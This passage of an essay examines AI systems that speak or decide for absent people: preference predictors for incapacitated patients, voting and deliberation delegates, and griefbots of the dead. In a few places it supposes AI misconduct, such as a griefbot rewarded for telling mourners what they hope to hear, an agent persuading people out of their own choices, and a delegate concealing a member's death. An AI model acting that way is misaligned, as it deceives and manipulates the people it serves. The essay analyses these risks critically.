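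Rid and Wendler considered three roles for this estimate. It could simply inform the conversation between doctor and surrogate. It could be a "weak default", which the doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default", which they set aside only for a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Ana's brother could veto a weak default, but to overturn a strong one he would have to produce evidence about her, which could be hard if all he has is a lifelong impression.

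Patients seem to like the idea of preference predictors. In a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part if they lost capacity (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*). Relatives welcome the information but are less willing to give up control. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported predictors. A common view, however, was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. The other five surrogates would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

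Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first working version, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer data on personal preferences. They trained each model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their own partners did.

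This is good evidence that a predictor can match or outperform a close relative on one common question. But the participants were survey respondents, not intensive care patients, and accuracy alone does not show how much better the models did than a rule that always gives the more popular answer.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics object that the population-based predictor decides Ana's treatment by other people's values. She might be in the minority who want the ventilator, for reasons that no demographic category captures. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore proposed the P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). This version would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts and health records.

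People could also provide data for the model while they are well, by answering questions about treatment or making a series of choices between, for example, a longer life and less pain. After a patient lost capacity, her relatives could add their own answers about her. Engineers could repeat the medical material more often during training so that it counted for more than her shopping history.

The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how certain she would be and how strongly she would feel about it. It would also predict how she would want others to decide, for example how much say her family should have. Earp and colleagues see it as an aid to surrogates and doctors, who would still make the decision.

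Nobody has yet tested this design. In a 2026 paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp and colleagues say they have not finished a detailed prototype. Any claim about how accurately it would predict treatment choices, a patient's certainty or the family's role is still conjecture.

The nearest experiment used a simpler method. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to "train" an agent to speak for them. The participants chose the activities and goals that mattered most to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. GPT-4o received these answers in its prompt, with no fine-tuning. Each participant then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with the family in conflict. They decided whether they would want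 CPR before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but its recommendation matched their own earlier choice in 56 (75%). In nine of the 65 cases, participants had chosen the opposite option and agreed with the agent after reading its argument. An agent can't persuade an unconscious patient, so 75% is the better measure of prediction. Picking the group's most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 choices, but that would have required knowing the results in advance.

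None of these tests involved patients who had lost capacity. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose it. Researchers would record their choices shortly before, compare these with predictions from earlier data, and question the patients again if they recover. Even a recovered patient's answers could not show for certain whether a prediction was right, since the illness might have changed her.

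### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Beatrice Marchegiani, who also co-wrote the critique of the phrase "digital twin", thinks the P4 would fail even if engineers managed to build it. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, starts from its two aims. The prediction should be accurate, and it should rest on evidence about this particular patient, since otherwise it has no advantage over the population-based version. Her argument is a dilemma:

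1. The patient's records either contain evidence of what she would want or they do not.
2. If they do, people can read that evidence directly, so the P4 is unnecessary.
3. If they do not, the P4 fills the gap with patterns from the general population, so it is unhelpful.

Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier she had messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the message itself is more useful because it shows when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning removes this context. If Alice had never written about such things, the P4 would still produce an answer, and her family could not tell that it was not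 based on her views.

In the most realistic case, the evidence about a patient's wishes conflicts. For years, Alice repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support was a sin. Recently she told a friend she had doubts, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. A model that gives more weight to views she expressed more often will probably reproduce the older one.

Marchegiani would instead build a *Patient Preference Retriever*, which searches the patient's records and quotes relevant passages, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors then weigh these passages. She accepts that this would expose more of the patient's private life, and that families might find a list of conflicting quotations harder to use than a single answer.

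Even this tool has to interpret the patient's record. In her sample output, registering as an organ donor counts as evidence against life support, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" counts as evidence for it. Neither inference is obvious, since many donors want every chance of survival and a believer may accept death calmly. An overseer can at least see these passages and disagree with how the tool sorted them, which would be impossible with a fine-tuned model.

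Earp and colleagues' 2026 defence answers earlier critics and appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper, but several of its arguments bear on hers. They say that engineers can adjust how strongly a fine-tuned model relies on the patient's data, and that a P4 could produce reasons for its predictions, for example by citing an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. They also insist that the P4 be compared with current practice, in which surrogates are often wrong and some patients have no surrogate.

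The cited email does not resolve the dilemma. The family can read the email themselves if it is real, and it is dangerous if the model made it up. Adjusting the training does not help either when the records contain nothing relevant to guide the adjustment.

The comparison with current practice is a better reply to the charge of unhelpfulness. A guess from population patterns can be useful, since the crude rule did as well as surrogates, and it may be the only guide available for a patient without relatives. This supports using the population-based predictor, which doctors can recognise as a statistical guess, but it does not justify presenting the same guess as the patient's own view.

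The dilemma is weakest where it divides evidence into relevant and irrelevant. Ana's records might contain no statement about ventilators but hundreds of small clues about how she weighed risk, pain and independence. No single message would settle the question, and her brother could not read them all. A model might combine the clues into a better prediction than his or one based on population data. Marchegiani would say that only values the patient expressed herself can justify a decision, but a pattern in her own choices seems closer to her values than her age and religion are.

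The defence does not establish that a model can do this, which has to be tested by experiment. Earp and colleagues cite the success of interview-based replicas on survey questions, but harder tests of digital twins have since been much less encouraging. Marchegiani's retriever is the safer tool for Ana's brother until the P4 outperforms both a population-based predictor and a surrogate who has seen the retrieved passages.

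### Helping people choose in advance

Funer and Hempeler would rather reduce how often anyone has to guess a patient's wishes. Since a directive is the patient's own decision, they want developers to put at least as much effort into digital tools that help people think through their wishes and write them down. Other writers have suggested combining the two approaches by having a P4 draft a directive from a person's records while she is well, for her to correct before signing.

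The workshops in Singapore give some idea of how such a tool might help. Nine of the 15 participants changed their stated preferences as they went through the scenarios, and one said that "minute nuances" could alter her choice. Ana might have written "no machines" on a form, then realised that she meant something narrower when a scenario involved a treatable pneumonia and a month on a ventilator.

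The nine reversals show the risk that a persuasive tool could replace the patient's choice with its own recommendation, which would later look like the patient's view in the directive. Sim and colleagues had participants record their choice before they saw the agent's. Any drafting tool should do the same and keep both versions.

Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Many people never write an advance directive, and those who do may not describe the situation they end up in. Better software might help with both problems, but doctors would still have to find the document and apply it.

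### Earlier wishes and present contentment in dementia

Unlike Ana in her coma, a person with dementia may have present wishes that conflict with her earlier ones. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped from day to day, and she seemed to him one of the happiest people he had ever known.

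The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that, while well, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. She then catches pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure. Dworkin argued that treating her would violate her autonomy and even go against her interests.

Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests*, such as pleasure and comfort, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole, such as dignity, achievement or loyalty to one's family. Margo can still enjoy her days, but she can no longer form or revise a view about what would make her life good. Her earlier view therefore still counts, because it was about her whole life, including this part. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according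 to their own character, and Margo last did that when she signed.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives the directive too much power over a contented patient. People who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them, and Margo can no longer reconsider. Many people also live day to day and care little about how their life fits together as a whole. Dresser added that if few memories and intentions connect Margo to the woman who signed, the signer may have had no more right to refuse the antibiotics for her than a stranger would. Even if she is the same person, Dresser thought society has good reason to protect a patient who enjoys her life and would benefit from simple treatment.

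Even a perfect predictor could not settle this dispute, because the P4 is meant to reflect the values a patient held when she was last autonomous, and following it for Margo assumes that those values should prevail. Earp and colleagues accept that a patient's current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right. Prince and colleagues would also give weight to her well-being, especially when the P4 predicts that she would refuse life-sustaining treatment.

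Dworkin's argument from autonomy also gives less support to a predictor than to a directive. It depends on Margo having made a decision, and a model's estimate that she would probably have refused antibiotics is not her decision. His argument from critical interests could still apply, since her old emails might show what she thought a good life was. But letting a happy patient die based on an inference requires accepting both his view of her interests and the model's accuracy.

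If Ana feared dementia more than a coma, she could write down whether her earlier wishes should still apply if she developed dementia and was content. Dworkin would follow that instruction, but Dresser would still question whether Ana could have known what she was giving up.

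## Voting and deliberating for absent people

Suppose Ana is healthy but trekking for three weeks without a phone. While she is away, the flat owners in her building vote online on whether to insulate the outer walls, which would cost her 9,000 euros and lower her tenants' heating bills. Her agent could vote for her. Unlike a patient who may never wake up, Ana will come home and can say how she would have voted. Like the participants in the Singapore workshops, she should answer before she sees the agent's vote and reasons. Her answer will come too late to change the result unless the owners allow objections after a vote.

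### Plans for organisations that vote online

The most developed plans for voting agents come from *decentralised autonomous organisations*, or DAOs. Members usually vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, and software carries out the result. Research cited in *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) found that turnout is often well below 10% and that a few large holders can dominate.

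NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* describes three overlapping stages for using AI agents in the governance of the NEAR blockchain. Agents would first support human decisions through a dashboard, planned for late 2025. A "Delegate Agent" would then represent individual members from early 2026, and a "Manager Agent" would later coordinate their decisions. Under a draft of the roadmap, members could give a delegate more freedom on some issues than on others, and would rate it after every proposal. Ana's agent stopped receiving this kind of feedback after her accident.

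These plans are well ahead of practice. Rettig (2025), in *H-AI-L to the Chief*, announced work on an "AI President" to govern NEAR. House of Stake, the body through which NEAR's token holders vote, says in *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* that it is "actively developing verifiable AI delegates". There is no public sign that any of these delegates has cast a member's vote.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal voting agents in February 2026. Each agent would infer its owner's votes from her past words and actions, and would ask her when it was unsure and the question was important. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes him as calling "AI becomes the government" dystopian. BeTrueCore, promoting a rival voting system in *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, accepts that low turnout is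 a problem but would rather protect people's own votes with cryptography. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes a similar system for whole countries, in which each citizen's agent would vote on every law and the citizen could step in.

If Ana's agent asks her during the trek, it will get no answer. It could abstain, but if half of all owners must approve the insulation, abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

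Capponi and colleagues tested a voting agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and report that its votes strongly agreed with the actual results. But they told the agent to choose whatever would most help the organisation grow in the long term, so it did not represent any particular member.

### How AI-delegated deliberation works

Before a group votes, its members usually discuss what to propose. In *AI-delegated deliberation*, agents take part in this discussion for people who are absent. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe the first public website for it, which works as follows:

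1. The agent interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory file.
2. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows her views well enough. It writes an opinion for her without contacting her.
3. It reads the other agents' opinions and may propose a statement that the whole group could accept. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the website picks a winner by comparing them in pairs.
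4. The user can correct the memory, the opinion or the ranking at any time, and the website then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows her the action most likely to have misrepresented her.

When an agent interviews a person to record their views, its questions can change those views. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

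By May 2026, Habermolt had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 is the closest possible match. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memory files did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that agents were partly expressing the language model's own views.

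Only eight of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when little depends on the outcome. Correcting an agent's memory affects only its future opinions, so users have to find and fix the old ones themselves.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. Low and colleagues had two AI judges rate how easily a policymaker could act on them, from 1 to 5, and they averaged 2.2 and 1.5. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented the agents' views less well overall. No users took part in this comparison, so it does not show which statements they would have accepted.

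In an earlier experiment, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) compared agents with real participants, using discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants in groups of three to five wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a shared statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers replaced one person's criticism, or everyone's, with text from a language model and compared the revised statements.

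Text from ordinary models led to statements that participants would have liked less, while text from models trained on other people's criticisms caused little or no loss. However, these results rely on a second model's estimates of how much participants would agree, and nobody asked the participants themselves. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, which makes a poor representative look better than it is. For example, one participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but the smaller trained model replaced this with a remark that the draft captured the issue well. If the mediator would have ignored the warning anyway, leaving it out would not lower the model's score.

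### Predicting a vote and having permission to cast it

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested how well models predict political choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers repeatedly chose between two policies from the main candidates' programmes. Six models were trained on half of the volunteers and then predicted the choices of the other half. The best, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that always picked the policy of the candidate on the volunteer's side, so they had learned something beyond party loyalty.

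However, the six models were given only facts such as age, education and political leaning about the people whose choices they predicted, so two people with the same description would get the same prediction. All six were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a delegate still needs records of its principal's own choices.

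Predicting a person's vote perfectly would not give an agent the authority to cast it. A neighbour with a signed proxy from Ana may vote for her even if he guesses her choice wrong, but a program without her permission is not allowed to, even if it has never been wrong about her. The other owners have to pay for the insulation if they lose, so they can reasonably object to a vote that no owner cast or authorised.

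On her page, Ana tells the agent to manage her two flats and do nothing else in her name. The insulation affects the flats, but it is unclear whether "manage" includes committing her to a shared project that costs more than eleven times her repair limit. A mandate to vote needs a clear scope, spending limit and end date, like the rest of her directive. It should also specify whether the agent must vote as she would or for her benefit, since Fulay and colleagues found that the two can lead to different votes.

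Low and Duys accept that predicting a person's views does not give an agent a mandate to speak for them. They add that people learn by arguing with each other and may lose the habit if agents argue on their behalf. They worry less about this when nobody would otherwise speak for the absent person.

### Changes of mind during deliberation

Ana might oppose the insulation when she leaves for her trek but change her mind if she heard an elderly neighbour describe his damp bedroom. The agent can read what he wrote, but it has to guess how much his story would have moved her. Two studies from September 2026 suggest that models are bad at such guesses.

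*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. A panel of citizens answered surveys at the start, after studying information, and after a three-day discussion. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0%, then 59.3%, then 59.2%. The researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' records, gave them summaries of the arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. With all six models tested, the agents ended up favouring a halt, with support for resuming between 31% and 49%.

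The debate seems to have made little difference. When agents spoke without seeing what others said, the final results were within nine points of those from the debates. Agents also changed sides less often when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. By contrast, *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* found that models follow other people's opinions more readily than humans do, so the error may depend on how researchers set up the exchange. The Korean agents had only five facts about each person, and three rounds of debate are much less than a three-day meeting.

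Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared language models with 526 American voters who read and discussed balanced briefings in 2019. The voters' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on an 11-point scale after the discussions. The researchers gave the models the voters' personal details and the same briefings. In the models' answers, hostility rose by 0.50 points for GPT-5.1, hardly changed for DeepSeek V3, and fell five to seven times as much as the voters' had for three other models.

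When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model's change of position is therefore weak evidence that it has weighed an argument as a person would. The main test included no discussion, but that cannot explain why an article about pasta reduced hostility.

Ana's agent should therefore present the views she recorded and save the new arguments for her to consider when she returns. If the decision can wait three weeks, the agent should ask the owners to postpone it. If it can't, the agent should follow her written instructions for such votes, and not switch sides even if it predicts that the neighbour's story would have persuaded her.

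### A thousand delegates with the same mistake

Mistakes by individual delegates would matter less if they cancelled out. The Condorcet jury theorem, set out in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), gives conditions under which large groups are reliable. If voters choose between two options, make mistakes independently, and each have the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

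Suppose 1,000 absent members would all vote yes, and each has a delegate that votes as its principal would 80% of the time. If the delegates err independently, about 800 vote yes. This number typically varies by √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13 votes, so there is practically no chance of losing the majority. If the delegates all make the same mistakes, all 1,000 vote no 20% of the time, and the group is no more accurate than a single delegate.

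Real groups disagree, and then a shared leaning can reverse the result. Suppose that 600 members would vote yes and 400 no:

| Who votes | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| The members themselves | 600 | 400 |
| Delegates with independent mistakes, on average | 560 | 440 |
| Delegates whose mistakes all favour no | 400 | 600 |

Both sets of delegates are 80% accurate. Independent mistakes turn about 120 yes votes into no and 80 no votes into yes, which leaves a smaller yes majority. In the last row, all 200 mistakes go the same way. If the members would split 520 to 480, delegates making independent mistakes would still produce a tie or the wrong winner about 18% of the time.

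A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a group is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of delegates and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 delegates are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model. At 0.53, the 1,000 delegates are equivalent to about two independent ones. Delegates with different people's records should have less correlated mistakes, but the Habermolt opinions suggest that separate records do not make them independent.

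Using models from several companies may not make their votes much more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI models was worth about 2.2 independent votes when judging other models' answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard, even if the models are otherwise independent. Shared mistakes distort a vote whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If people's records contain too little information to predict their votes on a question, switching to another model will not prevent these mistakes.

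An organisation could check whether its delegates share a leaning by asking 100 randomly chosen members to vote for themselves. In the 600–400 example, about 20 would disagree with their delegates. If the delegates' mistakes were independent, about 12 of those 20 delegates would have wrongly voted no and 8 yes. If all 20 had wrongly voted no, the organisation should suspend delegated voting on that question. The check works less well if the members who reply differ from those who can't be reached.

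### Whether a vote should continue after death

A Habermolt agent joins discussions on a schedule without contacting its user, so it could continue after she dies. Whether a voting agent should continue depends partly on where the vote comes from. A citizen's vote in a national election belongs to her personally. At House of Stake, members get voting power by locking up tokens, as its head of governance explains in *Hello NEAR Community!*. Ana's vote in her building also comes from what she owns, in her case flats, which someone will inherit.

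Several arguments support letting her agent continue. If the dead can have interests, Ana may still have a stake in how the building's owners treat her tenants. Her estate also has to pay its share of any project, and if it had no vote, the other owners could impose costs on it. In a DAO, dropping dead members' votes would give the remaining large holders more power. Some American states also provide a limited precedent by counting a postal ballot even if the voter dies before election day.

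But a postal ballot records a choice the voter made herself, whereas an agent voting on a new question can only guess what she would have chosen. Ana can no longer withdraw her permission, and her heirs, who will live with the result, may disagree with her.

Permanent votes would also accumulate. Suppose an organisation always has 1,000 living members, and ten die and are replaced each year. If the dead keep their votes, they hold a third of all votes after 50 years and half after 100. Their votes could then block changes that nearly every living member wants.

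Inactive votes are a security problem too. ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, approved a programme in 2026 to encourage members to move voting power from idle wallets to active delegates. In the *Delegation Incentives Program* proposal, avsa.eth argues that this makes ENS safer. An AI delegate could hide a member's death by making her wallet look active.

The case for ending the agent's votes is stronger. Protecting the estate is a good reason to pass a vote to an executor or heir, but not to let an agent keep it indefinitely. An executor or heir can listen to the other owners and answer for the decision. A reasonable exception is a vote that Ana wrote down herself on a proposal that was already open when she died, if the organisation's rules allow it. On anything new, her agent should abstain until the executor takes over.

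## Replicas of the dead and the people who talk to them

Ana's page forbids her agent to write to anyone as though it were her, but the ban applies only to the agent. A month after the funeral, her brother could give a company ten years of her messages, pay for a subscription and ask the resulting griefbot whether she had forgiven him for missing their mother's last birthday. Ana never agreed to this, but it may comfort him, and the company earns money for as long as he keeps subscribing.

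### The dead person, the mourner and the company

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes three parties whose interests a designer should consider. The *data donor* is the person whose messages and recordings go into the replica. The *data recipient* holds that material after the death, and the *service interactant* talks to the replica. Ana's brother would be both recipient and interactant. If his teenage daughter also used the replica, she would be only an interactant, with no say in what went into it. The company also has interests, and the paper uses three invented products to show how all these interests can conflict.

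A woman uses the first product, MaNana, to recreate her grandmother from old texts and voice messages, without the grandmother's consent. She likes the result until her free premium trial ends and the replica starts recommending a food delivery service in her grandmother's style. She feels she has disrespected her grandmother. She wants to retire the replica with some dignity, but the company offers no way to do this.

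In the second scenario, a dying mother uses a product called Paren't to leave a replica of herself for her eight-year-old son. The replica helps him at first, but as it adapts to him, its answers become confusing and it suggests that the two of them will soon meet in person. The mother consented and meant well, but she cannot see what the replica now tells him.

The third product, Stay, creates a conflict between the wishes of the dead person and those of the mourners. A father secretly buys a twenty-year subscription, hoping to comfort his adult children. After his death, one of them ignores the replica and gets a stream of emails written in the father's voice. Another talks to it, becomes exhausted, and feels guilty about abandoning it. They cannot suspend the service without breaching the contract their father signed.

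Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that both the donor and the replica's users consent, that only adults have access, and that companies plan a respectful way to retire replicas. Their scenarios are fictional, so they illustrate possible conflicts but don't measure how often such conflicts occur. How a company charges probably affects the risk to mourners, because a subscription service loses income when a mourner feels better and leaves. A single fee would remove this incentive to keep mourners using the replica.

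Asking a griefbot about something the dead person would have refused to discuss can show whom it serves. Suppose Ana never talked about her divorce. A griefbot built to serve her would also decline to, while one built for her brother might tell him whatever is in her messages. A company that wanted him to come back the next day might prefer a griefbot that hinted it would tell him more later.

### First-person and third-person ghosts

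*Designing Conversations with the Dead* examined what mourners want from a replica. Jack Manning and four colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder recruited 16 adults aged 22 to 50, each of whom chose a dead relative or friend to talk to. Ten chose a grandparent. Only two participants had lost the person within the past year, and three had lost them at least twenty years earlier.

Before the session, each participant briefly described the dead person's character, way of talking and relationship with the participant. The researchers put this description into a prompt for GPT-4 and prepared two versions of the replica. One spoke as the dead person, in the first person, and the other spoke about them in the third person, like a family archivist. Participants spent about 20 minutes with each version, in random order, using the text chat on Zoom.

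A human operator, with their camera off, copied each of the participant's messages into ChatGPT, checked the reply, sometimes edited it lightly, and pasted it into the chat. This took 60 to 90 seconds each time, so there was time for at most 20 replies. The participants had met the operator at the start and knew they were talking to a simulation.

Even so, many participants found the first-person version powerful. One man said it "felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa", and a woman said it gave her closure she had badly needed. Another woman thanked her grandmother's replica for keeping a childhood promise to visit her after death. The third-person version gave people more room to reflect, and one participant preferred it because the first-person version was "almost too real". Others found the third-person version cold or awkward.

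Changing the wording created less distance than the researchers expected. Several participants called the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself as speaking *about* their relative. One man asked it for advice as if it were his grandfather, got an answer about what his grandfather would have said, and replied, "That sounds like him." Nobody made the opposite mistake of treating the first-person version as a narrator.

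Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One man's replica of his stepfather had the background right but opened with a greeting the stepfather would never have used, and the man said "that's not him anymore". A woman accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment her grandmother had used, but was put off by other Spanish phrases. One participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the bot had come up with it. GPT-4 had written it from a short description, without any of the dead person's own messages.

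A replica could seem authentic by accident. One woman thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother because it talked at her without much interest in her replies, as her grandmother had. The researchers hadn't known about this habit.

### Why a satisfied mourner is weak evidence of fidelity

In the Colorado study, participants described a dead person, GPT-4 wrote replies to fit the description, and the same participants judged whether the replies felt right. A high rating therefore showed that the replica matched their memory of the person. A man who remembered his grandfather as gentler than he was might rate a gentle replica higher than a more accurate one.

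Using the dead person's own messages would make the test less circular, but the mourner would still know only part of the person. Ana's brother can recognise her jokes and notice a greeting she would never have used, but he can't tell whether the griefbot is right about what she thought of her work or her friends, because she rarely discussed them with him. His objections are useful evidence that something is wrong, but his approval is much weaker evidence that the griefbot is accurate, especially on matters he never knew about.

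Some true answers are also unwelcome. Suppose Ana never forgave her brother for missing the birthday, and said so in a letter she didn't send. He would probably rate a griefbot higher if it forgave him. If the company trained the next version on such ratings, it would reward the model for telling mourners what they hoped to hear.

Measuring fidelity would require a test like the one Ana gave her agent, using answers of hers that the company had never seen. Her brother might rate the griefbot 4.7 out of 5 even if it matched only nine of 20 such answers about family matters. His rating measures how much he likes the conversations, while the number of matches measures how well the replica predicts Ana.

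Satisfaction still matters. Someone who wants a comforting conversation and understands that it is fiction may not need the replica to be faithful to the dead person, just as a reader can enjoy a historical novel with invented dialogue. But a mourner who asks a replica whether his sister forgave him usually wants to know whether she did, and a satisfaction rating does not show whether he took the reply as fiction or as her actual view.

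### When a replica changes the mourner's memories

People often remember events together. A brother and sister talking about a childhood holiday can each supply details the other has forgotten, and both come away with a fuller story. The philosopher Pii Telakivi argues that conversational AI, including existing products such as HereAfter AI, can already be a "quasi-social" partner in this kind of shared remembering. On this view, a griefbot differs from a photo album because it responds to the mourner and helps shape the story.

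The replica also lacks Ana's memory of the holiday. She could have told her brother that it rained all week. If he writes that he remembers the beach at Lagos, the language model will most likely reply warmly and add a plausible detail, such as the red bucket they fought over, whether or not there was a bucket. He might doubt it at first, but people often remember a detail after forgetting where it came from, and a year later he could tell his daughter about the bucket as his own memory.

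If the system stores its conversations, the mistake about the bucket becomes part of the record it draws on, and later mentions seem to confirm it. A second relative who uses the same griefbot may also hear about the bucket and come to "remember" it.

An experiment on eyewitnesses suggests how easily a chatbot can create false memories. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked some of them questions, five of which were misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the questions in a survey. The number of false memories had not fallen a week later.

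The experiment used a short video of strangers and deliberately misleading questions. A man's memories of his own sister are richer, which may protect him. But he also has strong reasons to want certain things to be true, and he may talk to the griefbot hundreds of times. His memories of small details are probably the most vulnerable, because nobody has any reason to check them.

A company could reduce the risk by making the griefbot mark which statements come from the dead person's records and which it has made up, and by keeping the griefbot's past replies out of those records. But a company might not do this, because a source note after every sentence would spoil the natural rhythm that the participants in Colorado wanted. One woman also asked for shorter replies and emojis.

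### Secrets, inventions and the wrong listener

A false memory of a red bucket does Ana little harm, but other statements could damage her reputation, and she can no longer deny or explain them.

A griefbot can reveal a dead person's secrets. Suppose Ana's archive includes messages about a debt she had hidden from her family. Her brother asks an innocent question about money, and the griefbot mentions the debt. A test that rewarded accuracy would count this accurate answer as a success.

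The griefbot can also invent something discreditable about her. If asked why she was so short of money one winter, it might answer that she gambled, because that is a common explanation in the text the model learned from. Her brother may believe it because the griefbot has been right about so many other things, and he might never mention it to anyone who could correct him.

The third danger is that a replica says something accurate to the wrong person. Ana once told her friend Marta that her brother's phone calls wore her out. She meant it that evening, and a replica could fairly repeat it to Marta. But Ana would never have told her brother. If the replica tells him, it fails to represent her even if every word is hers, because what she chose to keep from each person was part of who she was.

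A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. Quoting only from Ana's real messages would prevent most fabrications, but it would expose her secrets in her exact words. Training the model to be discreet would protect her secrets, but its evasive answers might mislead her brother about what she thought. Creating a separate replica for each person, built only from what Ana said to them, would solve much of the problem. Her brother's griefbot would then have no data about the debt. But it could still make up an explanation for the missing money, and its archive would still include a message that Ana sent him in anger.

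### Comfort and harm

The Colorado participants were largely positive about the experience, which is evidence of short-term comfort. In an earlier study, Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who used chatbots, some to simulate the dead person and others as a listener, friend or emotion coach, and described several ways the chatbots helped them cope. Mourners can use a griefbot at any hour and talk about their loss as often as they want. It may also let them say things they never said while the person was alive.

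The main harm people worry about is dependence. One Colorado participant feared coming to rely on the voice, and compared it to people falling in love with AI characters. Another imagined months of use and said, "I don't know if I would like the person I would become." Participants worried mostly about other people. A woman who had found her own conversation meaningful thought her brother could become addicted to asking a replica why the death had happened, since "no answer would ever be enough".

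Neither side of this evidence is strong. The Colorado participants talked to each version once, so they could report how it felt but could only guess about dependence. They had volunteered and said they were emotionally ready, and most had lost the person years before. Xygkou and colleagues interviewed active chatbot users, a group that probably excludes people who tried one and hated it. People may also predict dependence in others because they have read about it in the news.

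A better study would follow recently bereaved adults for a year, giving some of them a griefbot and asking others to write letters to the dead person. Researchers would then compare the two groups' sleep, work and contact with friends. The comparison matters because grief often eases with time, and writing to the dead may bring some of the same relief without involving a company or an invented reply. The researchers should also report the worst outcomes separately, because a griefbot that mildly comforts nine people and keeps the tenth from leaving the house could look good on average.

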